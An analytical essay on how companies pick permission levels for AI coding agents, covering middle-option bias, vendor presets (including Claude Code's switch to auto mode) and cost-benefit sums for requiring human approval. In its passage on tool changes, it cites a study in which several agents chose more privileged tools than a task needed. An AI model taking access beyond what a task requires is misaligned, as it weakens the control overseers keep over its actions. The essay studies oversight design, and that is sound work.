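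It's hard to say which attribute most teams put first. Simonson and Tversky speculate that shoppers give quality more weight because it is the goal of a purchase, while price is a means to it. People deploy agents to get work done, so by the same reasoning productivity would be the goal, and developers would lean towards permissive settings. A security team might well see its goal differently. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode would fit the productivity row, but it would also fit if many people just dislike prompts and would turn them off whatever other options they had.

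Müller (2011), in *To Be or Not to Be Price-Conscious*, found that priorities matter in real purchases too. He asked 233 female students at a German university to choose between brands of toothpaste and shampoo, with the option of buying neither. A random draw then made one of each student's choices binding, so she might have to pay for the product with her own money. When Müller added an expensive premium toothpaste to the range, the middle brand's share rose from 33% to 50% among students who said they shopped for quality, but only from 15% to 18% among those who shopped on price.

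By analogy, adding a very strict permission level to a menu might persuade safety-minded administrators to give up the loosest one. It would probably have little effect on developers who mainly want the agent to stop asking for approval.

Kivetz and colleagues treat polarization and compromise as two ends of a continuum, because people may avoid the extremes on both attributes but avoid one extreme much more strongly. Many real choices probably fall between the rows of the table.

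### From shoppers to organizations

The basic result has held up well. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times its average. It tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, and stronger when the options differed in more ways, when researchers described them without numbers, and when the products were practical ones. Permission levels have all of these last three features, so the effect may well occur there too. That is only an extrapolation from shopping, though, and the meta-analysis also found that different ways of measuring the effect can give contradictory answers about what strengthens it.

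*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier analysis of 83 comparisons, found no significant difference in the effect between undergraduates and other people, so the use of student samples is less of a problem than one might expect.

The larger weakness is that most participants had nothing at stake. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, counted 134 tests of the compromise effect in leading marketing journals. Only 17 (13%) made at least some participants pay for what they chose, 22 let at least some participants choose nothing, and two took place where people shop.

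These omissions probably inflate the effect. Lang lists two studies in which the effect was weaker when choices were binding, and one that found no clear difference between binding and non-binding choices. It was also weaker in a study that let people decline to buy, and in another among people who knew the product well. Müller's experiments show that the effect can still occur when choices are binding and people can decline to buy. In his second experiment, which covered five kinds of product, the middle brand gained an average of 16 percentage points against the cheaper one.

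A company choosing a permission level has real stakes, can decide not to deploy the agent at all, and may have administrators who know the product well. These conditions suggest a weaker effect than in a classroom, at least for security specialists. A developer who has just installed a coding agent and wants to get past the settings screen is more like Simonson's students.

Real menus also have more than three options. According to *Seemingly More Extreme*, which reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set is more likely to contain several options near each end, so any one of them looks less extreme. In Claude Code's list of six modes, auto mode may seem moderate partly because the list also includes bypass mode. Auto mode's automated reviewer is a better reason to call it a middle path, but a user could reach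 the same view just by reading the list.

People in organizations often make these decisions together, so studies of pairs are relevant. *Dyadic Compromise Effect* reports the compromise effect in pairs of students and in married couples choosing retirement investments. A pair was likely to favour the middle option when the partner with more at stake tended to favour it. Teaching people about the effect seemed to reduce it.

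In a study summarized by Boston College, Hristina Nikolova and Cait Lamberton ran four experiments with 1,204 students and a fifth with 673 people online. Pairs that included at least one woman favoured the middle option, as individuals do, while pairs of men tended to choose an extreme. Nikolova argues that men avoid compromise in front of other men because they see it as feminine. If this held at work, two male engineers choosing a permission level together would be less likely to settle in the middle than either would be alone. However, the participants were choosing printers, hotels and grills, so the study is weak evidence of how a security team would behave.

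Groups can also reach the middle by bargaining. Kivetz and colleagues imagine a company that buys mid-range software because its marketing chief wants the most sophisticated product and its finance chief wants the cheapest. A head of engineering and a head of security could settle on a permission level in the same way. To an outsider, the outcome would look like a compromise effect, even if neither of them likes middle options. Kivetz and colleagues hypothesized that group decisions would strengthen the effect, but did not test this. They did run an experiment in which MBA students played facility managers choosing business equipment, but it tested a different effect, in which a poor-value option makes a similar one look good.

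### Location prompts on phones

Location settings on phones come closest to a large real-world trial of a three-level permission menu. In 2019, Google's Android 10 let people choose whether an app could use their location all the time, only while they were using the app, or never. iPhones had offered similar choices since 2017.

A high share of users choosing "while using the app" for location access would not show that they prefer middle options. A restaurant finder needs a user's location while it is open and has no obvious need for it at other times. The middle setting allows the access the app needs and withholds the rest, as the principle of least privilege recommends. A careful user would therefore choose the same setting as someone who always picks the middle.

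Comparing apps could help show whether people choose the middle option for its position or because it suits the app. An app that shares a child's location with a parent has to work when it is closed, so a careful user who wants that service would choose "all the time". If people chose "while using the app" as often for this app as for a restaurant finder, they would probably be responding to the option's position. They would probably be thinking about the app if their choices followed what each app needed.

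The companies also changed their menus in a way that could serve as a natural experiment, though no published study appears to have used it to look for a compromise effect. Within about a year of Android 10, the first prompt on both systems no longer offered constant access but did offer a one-time permission, so "while using the app" became the most permissive option instead of a middle one. If its middle position had been a large part of its appeal, it should have lost some users to refusal. That loss would be hard to measure, because many people who would have chosen constant access would have moved to "while using the app", and some of its users would have moved to the one-time option.

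### An experiment on permission menus

Simonson's calculator test could be adapted fairly directly to permission levels. He ordered five calculators from simple to complex and showed each group three neighbouring ones, so that the same calculator was the middle option for one group and an end option for another. The retailer from the earlier example has five natural permission levels, and their losses can be worked out as before.

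| Level | What runs without asking | Prompts a week | Expected loss a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1,255 | $0 |
| 2 | Reads | 255 | $1 |
| 3 | Reads and edits | 55 | $21 |
| 4 | Reads, edits and emails | 5 | $121 |
| 5 | Everything | 0 | $2,621 |

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning administrators to see levels 1 to 3, levels 2 to 4, or levels 3 to 5. Administrators with a reasoned preference for level 3 would choose it from all three menus, while those who just like the middle would choose level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the menu. The second group would therefore accept expected losses of anywhere from $1 to $121 a week, depending on which levels they were shown.

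Levels 2 and 3 are the useful pair to compare because both appear on the first two menus. Suppose that out of 100 administrators, 10 prefer level 1, 25 prefer level 2, 30 prefer level 3, 20 prefer level 4 and 15 prefer level 5, and that each takes the nearest level if their favourite is missing. On the first menu, 25 choose level 2 and 65 choose level 3, so level 3 gets 72% of their combined total. On the second menu, level 2 gains the people who prefer level 1, and level 3 loses those who prefer levels 4 and 5. Now 35 choose level 2 and 30 choose level 3, so level 3's share falls to 46%.

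If half of these administrators ignored the details and picked the middle option, Level 3's share would rise from 34% on the first menu to 79% on the second. The share would move in opposite directions under the two explanations, so a fairly simple statistical test would be enough to tell them apart. In Simonson's version of the experiment, the 24-function calculator's share against the 16-function one rose from 49% to 63% when it became the middle option.

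Some precautions would make the result more convincing:

- Everyone should read descriptions of all five levels first, as Simonson and Tversky's students did with the cameras, so that no menu reveals anything new about what exists.
- The screen should not preselect an answer, because a preset has a pull of its own.
- The order on the screen should vary, to separate the middle of the range from the middle of the list.
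- Participants should be able to decline to use the agent.
- They should then do a task with the agent at the level they chose, losing time to every prompt and part of their payment to every uncaught mistake.

Researchers could also test the blame explanation more fairly than Simonson could in a classroom by telling half of the participants that a manager would review their setting. In another version, they could keep the levels the same and change only the label, calling level 4 "balanced" for some participants and "high autonomy" for others.

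Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on permission levels for AI agents. Lang's review covers only choices between products and services. A vendor could run most of such an experiment by showing each of a few hundred administrators one of three versions of a settings screen. It would be better to use a test system, because a third of the administrators would see a menu that includes letting the agent change the live database without asking.

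## How much of the pattern comes from the vendor's preset?

If the vendor's preset is moderate, a company can end up with moderate permissions by keeping it, even if nobody there prefers middle options or has assessed any action.

Before August 2026, Claude Code's preset was Manual, at the cautious end of the range, so the preset can't explain why some users had moderate settings then. The preset is now auto mode, which Anthropic calls a "middle path". Users who ignore the settings now end up in the same mode as users who prefer a middle option, so counting users in auto mode doesn't distinguish the two groups.

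### Why people keep presets

Keeping the preset in Claude Code saves users the effort of learning what the modes do and deciding whether another would be better. The switch itself only takes pressing Shift+Tab, even in the middle of a session. But effort can also drive people away from a preset. A user who stays in Manual has to answer a long series of prompts. Auto mode removes most of those prompts, so it should keep more of its users than Manual did, even if people were equally reluctant to change the settings in both cases.

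People also read a preset as advice, just as they may trust the vendor to have offered a sensible range of options. They will follow that advice only if they trust the vendor, and an administrator might be wary because Anthropic benefits when its agents run for longer.

Finally, people treat the preset as something they already have, so they experience a change as a loss. In the camera example, a loss counted twice as much as an equal gain. Suppose auto mode is one step better than Manual on speed and one step worse on control. A team that switched from Manual to auto would gain 1 for speed and lose 2 for control, for a total of −1. Switching from auto to Manual would also total −1, because the gain would be in control and the loss in speed, so each team keeps the mode it started with.

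### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

For amounts, such as the money people donate, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, researchers can convert the two percentages to d with the formula d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ is the share who choose an option when it is the preset and p₂ is the share who choose it when it isn't.

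| Share choosing an option that isn't the preset | Share if it becomes the preset, d = 0.53 | d = 0.68 | d = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 38% | 45% |
| 30% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 81% | 87% |

If 30 of 100 teams chose auto mode while Manual was the preset, making auto mode the preset would raise that number to 63, assuming an average effect. That gain of 33 percentage points is close to the average of 27 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found in the studies of yes-or-no choices.

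The interval from 0.53 to 0.83 shows how uncertain the average is, but individual studies varied much more. The preset made the option significantly more popular in 46 of the 58 results, had no significant effect in ten, and made it significantly less popular in two. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor forecast of the effect in a new setting.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's preset saved effort, looked like advice or seemed to be the status quo. Presets had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo, although the status quo result weakened in a stricter analysis. Saving effort made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

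That doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies made it hard to switch. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention Chile as an example of harder switching. People there could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later needed a notarized statement. If a company requires a security review before anyone changes an agent's settings, switching is more like getting the notarized statement than ticking the box.

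### How much survives correction for publication bias

Journals may prefer striking results, which would make any average of published studies too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that estimates which results are missing, assuming that results should scatter evenly around the average. The method added eight estimated results and raised the average effect to 0.80, which suggests that, if anything, large effects were missing. They advise caution about their checks for bias because such tests can be misleading when results vary this much.

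Later work on nudges in general is less favourable. (Nudges change how a choice is presented without removing options, so they include reminders and labels as well as presets.) *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a meta-analysis that drew on more than 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. It concluded that, after this adjustment, "no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remains". *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disagreed with the original authors' optimistic reading.

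One way around the bias is to look at every trial an organization ran, published or not. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos of such trials with published ones. Nudges reported in academic journals raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two government-focused nudge units, covering 23 million people, the gain was 1.4 points.

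If preset effects shrank in the same proportion, the 27 points would become about 4. That is probably too low, because these figures mix presets with weaker kinds of nudge. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of presets separately at d = 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00. If 30% of people would choose an option anyway, that interval implies that between 38% and 78% would end up with it once it became the preset.

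Presets probably influence choices more than most nudges do. The published averages don't show whether a vendor that changed its preset would change the permission level at a few percent of its customers or at half of them.

### Does time to think remove the effect?

Companies can take weeks to choose a permission level, while participants in experiments usually decide in seconds. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) tested whether decision time matters by asking people if they wanted to donate a ten-cent bonus to charity. Some had two seconds to answer, and others had as long as they liked.

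Across all the experiments, which had 2,359 participants in total, the preset had a very large effect on people in a hurry. With two seconds to decide, 78% donated when donating was the preset and 33% when it wasn't. With unlimited time, the shares were 61% and 51%. In the largest experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 637 people, the shares with unlimited time were 66% and 64%.

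Some people may not have managed to change the answer in two seconds, although participants generally reported having had enough time. People in the "unlimited" condition also decided quickly, taking about six seconds on average in the two experiments for which White and colleagues give the times. The experiments therefore compare a rushed decision with a quick one, and provide little direct evidence about a decision that takes a month.

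A preset may still affect companies, even when they have time to review it. Every participant had to look at the question, but an administrator with six weeks to review a setting may never open the page.

White and colleagues cite a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Those employees weren't in a hurry, but they could put off thinking about the plan indefinitely.

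White and colleagues also sorted ten earlier papers by how long the decision probably took. All three papers on short decisions found the usual effect. Of the seven on long decisions, two found it, two found no effect, and three found a reversal, though one of those found it only among sceptical people. In one of the reversals, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when acceptance was the preset and 75% when it wasn't. Parents probably think hard about a vaccine, and some may resent the assumption that they will agree.

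By analogy, a vendor's preset should matter least in companies where someone has to review and approve the permission level before anyone uses the agent. It should matter most where nobody is responsible for the setting, which may be common, since Baron found that usually no single department was responsible for agents' access. Companies also have reasons to keep a preset that individual donors don't, because whoever changes it may have to test the new setting, explain it to colleagues and take responsibility for the results.

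### When cloud vendors changed their presets

Direct evidence on organizations is much thinner. Since October 2019, Microsoft has given new business customers a package called "security defaults". Among other things, it makes people confirm sign-ins with a second method, such as a phone app. When Microsoft extended the package to older customers in 2022, the company said that most organizations left it on, and that those using it had 80% fewer account compromises than Microsoft's customers overall.

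Most organizations may have kept the preset because it was the default, or because they wanted safer sign-in and were glad not to have to set it up. To tell the difference, we'd need to know how many similar organizations turned on the same protection when it was off by default. The figure on compromises has a similar weakness, because customers who use the package may differ in size and age from those who don't.

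Amazon made a comparable change to its S3 storage service in April 2023. Every new bucket (a container for files) now blocks public access by default, and the owner must remove the block to publish the contents. Existing buckets kept their settings. The same company may own buckets from just before and just after the change, which could allow a good comparison. A useful study would count how many of the newer buckets still had the block after a year, excluding those meant to be public, such as buckets holding a website's images.

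Both vendors moved the preset towards caution, and customers who keep it give up a little convenience. Anthropic's change to Claude Code reduced interruptions, so customers had less reason to undo it.

### How Claude Code's preset changed

Anthropic called the Manual preset "purposefully conservative" on March 24, 2026, when it introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve auto mode for a team, and developers then had to enable it themselves. Anyone using auto mode that spring had therefore opted into it, despite any tendency to keep the default.

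Auto mode became easier to reach over time. It came to the individual Pro plan in late May, and in early June Anthropic let customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds opt in. It was generally available by July 10. That month Anthropic also renamed the strictest mode, which the menus had called "default", to "Manual". The old name was itself a kind of recommendation, and Anthropic dropped it about a month before the strict mode stopped being the preset.

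Anthropic announced on August 7 that it would change the preset, citing tests in which auto mode's reviewer did at least as well as people who approve actions by hand. The company also said that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though teams that adopted it early may already have been more productive. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026), for the news site 9to5Mac, that the new preset took effect on August 14.

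Customers on the Enterprise plan kept Manual as their preset at first. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change and planned to extend it to them within about a month, but this took slightly longer. According to Anthropic's release notes, the new preset took effect on September 25 for customers who reach the model through other companies' clouds, and on September 28 for all remaining plans.

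| From | Pro, Max and Team plans | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 14 | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| August 14 | Auto | Manual | Manual |
| September 25 | Auto | Auto | Manual |
| September 28 | Auto | Auto | Auto |

In December 2026, auto mode is the preset on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with some exceptions. Sessions still start in Manual if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or if the model doesn't support auto mode. In the latest versions, non-interactive runs such as scripts also start in Manual. Companies that haven't updated the program may still have the old preset.

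### Who kept their old setting

The change applied only to people who had never chosen a starting mode. Anyone who had saved a different mode kept it, but might see a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic extended that offer on September 29 to customers on other companies' clouds. An administrator can set the starting mode for the whole organization with `defaultMode` in the managed settings, and the vendor's new preset doesn't affect it. Another setting, `disableAutoMode`, removes auto mode, even from sessions already using it.

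Pinned settings would be useful evidence because they record a decision. An organization that pinned Manual in September had probably considered auto mode and rejected it. An organization that pinned nothing may have reviewed the new preset and approved it, or may not have noticed the change.

When an administrator pins a permission level, that level is also a preset for everyone under that administrator. Garner Health, a customer in Anthropic's announcement, made auto mode the starting level for all 550 of its employees. The company chose that level deliberately, and Anthropic reports that Garner no longer depends on hand-compiled lists of permitted commands. But most of the employees may have accepted the level they were given, which both the vendor and their employer recommended.

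In October, Anthropic began to make auto mode the preset in most of its other apps, and this time it promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organizations switched. If White and colleagues are right, that email should weaken the preset's influence by prompting someone to look at the setting. It could also strengthen that influence by making the preset look even more like advice from the vendor.

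### Telling a preset from a preference

Suppose that a share k of teams keep whatever preset they get, and that the rest choose a mode for themselves, with a share m of those choosing auto mode. If the preset changes from Manual to auto mode, auto mode's overall share rises from (1 − k) × m to k + (1 − k) × m, an increase of k.

If auto mode went from 30% of teams to 63% when the vendor made it the preset, then 33% of teams keep whatever preset they get. The other 67% choose for themselves, and 45% of them (30/67) pick auto mode. A survey taken only after the change would show just the 63%, which would fit equally well if nobody followed presets and 63% of teams liked auto mode, or if 63% kept the preset and nobody chose auto mode on purpose.

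Even with data from before and after, m would not measure the compromise effect, because active choosers may pick auto mode for its automated reviewer rather than its place on the menu. Claude Code's design could help separate these two reasons. Pressing Shift+Tab offers bypass mode only to users who have enabled it, so for many others auto mode is the loosest mode they see.

Comparing these two groups directly would be misleading, because people who enable bypass mode presumably dislike prompts already. A vendor could instead show bypass mode to a random half of new users and compare how many in each half choose auto mode and how many choose Manual. As with the cameras, auto mode's share should rise relative to Manual's when bypass mode is visible if position matters, and fall if people have fixed preferences.

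The size of k is easier to estimate, because Anthropic changed the preset at different times for different customers. From August 14 to September 28, Team customers had the new preset and Enterprise customers had the old one. Suppose auto mode's share rose in that period from 30% to 63% of Team customers and from 25% to 31% of Enterprise customers. The 6-point Enterprise rise is roughly what publicity and a better product would have caused without the new preset, so the preset accounts for about 27 points of the 33-point Team rise.

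Several things would complicate that estimate:

- On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for the extra computation that auto mode's reviewer uses. Some may have switched because it was free. The week between that date and August 14 would give a rough idea of how many.
- Some new installations wrongly started their first session in Manual, until a fix that Anthropic's *Changelog* lists under version 2.1.251. Analysts would have to leave those sessions out or treat them separately.
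- People who answered the one-time question made a choice, so they shouldn't count as having kept a preset.
- Enterprise customers may differ from Team customers in how closely anyone reviews the settings, so the 27 points might not apply to them.

New accounts could help separate the reasons people keep a preset. A team that joined in October never had Manual as its preset, so it can't see auto mode as a loss of control it once had. If new teams stayed in auto mode much more often than teams that had spent a year in Manual, fear of loss would be a plausible reason for the difference.

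Anthropic could make most of these comparisons with its own records, but for a claim about organizations, it should count Garner Health as one decision even though the company has 550 employees.

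## When is it not worth assessing each action separately?

Assessing each action separately takes time that someone has to pay for, so a company could end up with one moderate permission level for everything even if nobody there favours middle options or trusts presets.

Suppose the company's agent has 12 tools, such as email, a calendar and a code repository. The company sorts its data into three classes (public, internal and confidential) and runs two environments (test and live). The same tool can be harmless with public data in the test environment and dangerous with confidential data in the live one, so a full assessment covers 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 cases. At 20 minutes each, that takes 24 hours, or about $2,000 if an engineer's time costs $85 an hour.

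This count is rough. Some of the 72 combinations will never come up, but an email tool probably needs two judgements per combination, because reading mail and sending it carry different risks.

### Comparing harm with interruptions

Suppose the 72 judgements sort everything the agent does into four types of action. For each type, the company can compare two weekly costs: the expected harm if the agent acts without asking (H), and the cost of people's time if it has to ask (A). The company should require approval when H is larger than A. Here are some invented figures for a small software firm:

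| Action | Expected harm a week if allowed | Cost a week of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | $5 | $200 | Allow |
| Edit | $40 | $300 | Allow |
| Send a message outside the company | $150 | $60 | Ask |
| Change the production system | $900 | $50 | Ask |

Asking about each read is expensive because there are so many. A ten-second prompt costs about 24 cents at $85 an hour, so 850 prompts cost about $200. Changes to the production system, which is the one customers use, are rare but need more thought. Five checks of seven minutes each cost about $50 in total.

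Choosing the cheaper option for every action costs $5 + $40 + $60 + $50 = $155 a week. That is the lowest total the firm can reach, and the formula for it is the sum of min(H, A) over all types of action. To find those settings, the firm pays $2,000 once and then, let's say, $50 a week to keep the assessment current. The number of weeks it takes to recover the $2,000 is

2,000 ÷ (weekly cost of the present level − 155 − 50).

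The last two columns of the next table repeat the calculation for a firm whose outside messages carry confidential data, which raises the expected harm from those messages from $150 to $1,500 a week.

| Permission level | Weekly cost | Weeks to repay assessment | Weekly cost with confidential messages | Weeks to repay assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $1,095 | About 2 | $2,445 | Under 1 |
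| Ask about everything | $610 | About 5 | $610 | About 5 |
| Middle level: ask only about production changes | $245 | 50 | $1,595 | Under 2 |
| Best setting for each action | $155 | – | $155 | – |

Like the retailer's figures, these totals assume perfect checking, so they overstate what asking achieves.

In the first case, the middle level is a sensible choice. It has the right setting for three of the four types of action, but it wrongly lets messages go out unchecked, which costs $90 a week more than asking would. A full assessment would correct this, but its upkeep would use up $50 of the $90. A firm that expects to replace its agent within a year therefore has little reason to do one. If the expected harm from messages were below $110 a week, the assessment would never repay its cost.

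With confidential messages, the same middle level is a mistake because it costs more than twice as much as asking about everything. An assessment would repay its cost in about ten days. The firm could have the same settings in both cases, so nobody could tell from the settings alone which case it was in.

The middle level is the cheapest single rule in the first case because it holds back production changes, which cause most of the harm. If the "production" system were really a test copy and bad changes to it cost only $20 a week, allowing everything would cost $215, while the middle level would still cost $245.

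One assessment can also serve 20 teams if they all use the same tools in the same way. Correcting the mistake about messages then saves $1,800 a week, which recovers the $2,000 in a little over a week. So large organizations should assess more than small ones, at least if their teams do similar work. Vendors have the largest scale of all, so a small firm has reason to rely on a vendor's sorting of actions. The exception is where the harm depends on something the vendor can't know, such as what is in the firm's messages.

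### When security costs more than the harm

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes a similar argument about why ordinary internet users ignore security advice. Advice is worth following only if it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

Herley's example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away a password. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell for it each year, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. Averaged over all users, that is 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the time it could save. Approving every read in the software firm's case isn't worth it either, since it costs $200 to avoid $5 of harm.

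Herley argued that security experts often miss this because they think about the worst case, while users respond to the average one. A phishing victim suffers about 270 times the average harm per user (1 ÷ 0.0037).

His conclusion doesn't apply to every action an agent takes. Asking before production changes is worthwhile by his test, because it costs $50 and prevents $900 of harm. A small company also can't rely on averages alone. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should pay more than $1,000 to avoid that risk. Herley's victims faced smaller losses, since they lost some hours and their banks usually refunded the money.

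### A limited budget for interruptions

Even when every request is worthwhile on its own, people may not put up with all of them. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they saw for themselves and for the organization. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply up to a point, after which their compliance falls off. They therefore advise organizations to manage employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

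In the software firm, that means ranking actions by the harm a check prevents per dollar of people's time. The ratio is 18 for production changes, 2.5 for messages, 0.13 for edits and 0.025 for reads. Suppose the staff will tolerate $80 of interruptions a week, which is a little under an hour. Checking production changes takes $50 of that, and the remaining $30 isn't enough to check all the messages. The middle level is then roughly the best the firm can sustain, even if it knows checking messages would be worthwhile.

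Asking about everything would take more than seven hours a week, and employees may not comply if a firm demands it. *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, by Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, draws on 118 interviews with employees of a multinational. It describes a response between obeying a policy and ignoring it, in which employees who feel unable to comply devise their own workarounds. The broad allow rules that many Claude Code users have saved look like similar workarounds. If such rules end up covering everything, the firm's expected harm returns to $1,095 a week, even though its official policy is the strictest available.

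Seventeen interviews can't establish how large anyone's attention budget is, and it probably varies a lot between people and jobs. But if attention is scarce, finding out that reads are safe is also useful because it frees up time to check something else.

### Rational inattention

Economists have a more general theory of when people should ignore information. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes people who could learn almost anything relevant to a decision but choose what to attend to because taking in information requires effort.

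In one of their examples, a manager sets a price without knowing the state of the market. Let L be the expected loss if the manager ignores the market completely, and let λ be the cost of processing a unit of information. Under the standard version of the theory, the share of the uncertainty that the manager should remove is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / 2L).

If λ is $100, a manager who stands to lose $1,000 should remove 95% of the uncertainty, and one who stands to lose $100 should remove half. A manager who stands to lose $50 or less should give the question no attention and set the price from what they already believe.

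A threshold similar to the one for prices applies to permission levels. A team that believes the vendor's middle level is roughly right, and that little is at stake, may do best not to examine its own actions. Maćkowiak and colleagues also note that when information is costly, people often do best to consider only a few options, and sometimes only one, which fairly describes a team with a single level.

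If this explains what organizations do, those with more at stake should assess more. In G2's interviews, most companies kept a person in charge of sensitive work, which fits this prediction. Evidence from quite different decisions also suggests that attention depends on incentives. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a survey in which New Zealand managers had more accurate views of the economy when they faced more competitors or expected to change their prices soon. In laboratory tests where people judged the mix of coloured balls on a screen, their attention also changed with the stakes.

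Contrary evidence comes from investors, who log in to their accounts less often after the market falls, apparently because they don't want to see bad news. An administrator who suspects that an agent has far too much access might avoid checking its permissions for the same reason.

Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had a chance to learn what is worth knowing, and less well for new, one-off ones. A recruiter who reads hundreds of CVs knows which lines to look at, but a company deploying its first agent doesn't have that kind of experience. It can't sensibly decide to ignore the stakes until it has some idea of how large they are.

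### When nobody knows the harm

The $5 and the $900 in the example are the hardest numbers for a real company to find. Herley ran into the same problem with passwords. Nobody knew how many people lost an account because they had written down a password or reused it, so nobody could show that the advice against these habits was worth following.

The company only needs to know whether the harm is larger or smaller than the cost of asking, so it doesn't need an exact figure. Asking about reads would become worthwhile only if the harm were 40 times the estimate, and asking about edits only if it were 7.5 times the estimate. Asking about production changes would remain worthwhile unless the harm were less than an eighteenth of the estimate. Messages are the only close call, because asking about them stops being worthwhile if the harm is less than 40% of the estimate.

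Wrongly allowing messages could also waste far more than wrongly asking about them. If the true harm is $20 a week, asking wastes $40. If it is $1,500, allowing them wastes $1,440. Given these two possibilities, a team that can't tell which is closer to the truth should ask unless it thinks the chance of the larger one is below about 3%.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the $900 comes from five production changes a week, each with a 1% chance of causing $18,000 of damage. About 52% of teams that let the agent make these changes without asking would have no accident in the first three months, and 7% would still have had none after a full year. Herley thought users understood their actual risks better than the experts did, partly because a great many of them had ignored the advice without apparent harm, but one team with one agent has far fewer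 cases to learn from.

Any estimate a team makes of the harm from a task is also uncertain because agents don't always keep to the tools the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could have used a tool with less access. Six of the 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of the scenarios.

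Assessing each action doesn't guarantee a useful answer, either. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the agent acted. If the software firm's assessor did that for every type of action, the firm would spend $2,000 on the assessment and then pay $610 a week for interruptions, much more than the middle level costs. However, "ask" may have been reasonable for some categories, and an experienced engineer might well do better than these participants, who had no professional software background.

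### When the tools keep changing

The $50 a week for upkeep pays for about 35 minutes of work, enough to assess fewer than two of the original cases. Each new tool adds six cases (three classes of data in two environments), which take two hours and cost $170 to assess. If the software firm adds a tool every month, upkeep averages about $39 a week, so the $50 is enough.

If the firm adds a new tool every two weeks, upkeep rises to $85 a week. Assessing each action separately then saves only $5 a week compared with the middle level, so the firm needs 400 weeks to recover the $2,000 it spent on the assessment. With a new tool every week, the assessment never pays for itself. A third environment, such as a separate system for one large customer, would add 36 cases and cost about $1,000 up front.

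When messages are confidential, the firm would save about $1,270 a week by replacing the middle level, even with a new tool every week, so the decision doesn't change. The pace of change therefore matters mainly when the middle level is already nearly right.

Permissions can go out of date when the task changes, even if the tools stay the same. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an attack that a token limited to reading one code repository would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which needs permission to write code, and the one after that might need another repository. Someone has to widen the permission each time and then remember to narrow it again. It is easier to grant enough access for all three tasks at the start, but that gives each task more access than it needs.

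Companies faced this problem with employees long before they had agents. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for giving permissions to whole roles because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. An accountant has the same access all year, even on days spent writing a report. The paper argues that companies don't have to do this with agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it. If that works reliably, the 20 minutes per case in the example could fall a lot, and the middle level would be the better choice much less often.

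### What system operators say goes wrong

System administrators describe weighing costs in a similar way. In *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, Bondar and Assal (2026) interviewed seven administrators and surveyed another 124 about how they decide which security weaknesses to fix. Those interviewed weighed costs against benefits informally. When time was short, they put off complicated fixes for minor problems, but the cost hardly mattered if they expected serious damage. Survey respondents prioritized severe problems over ones that were quick or easy to fix.

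These administrators already knew about the weakness, though, and many weaknesses have published severity scores. A company that hasn't assessed its agent doesn't know that the agent's messages are the problem, so it has to decide whether to look for problems.

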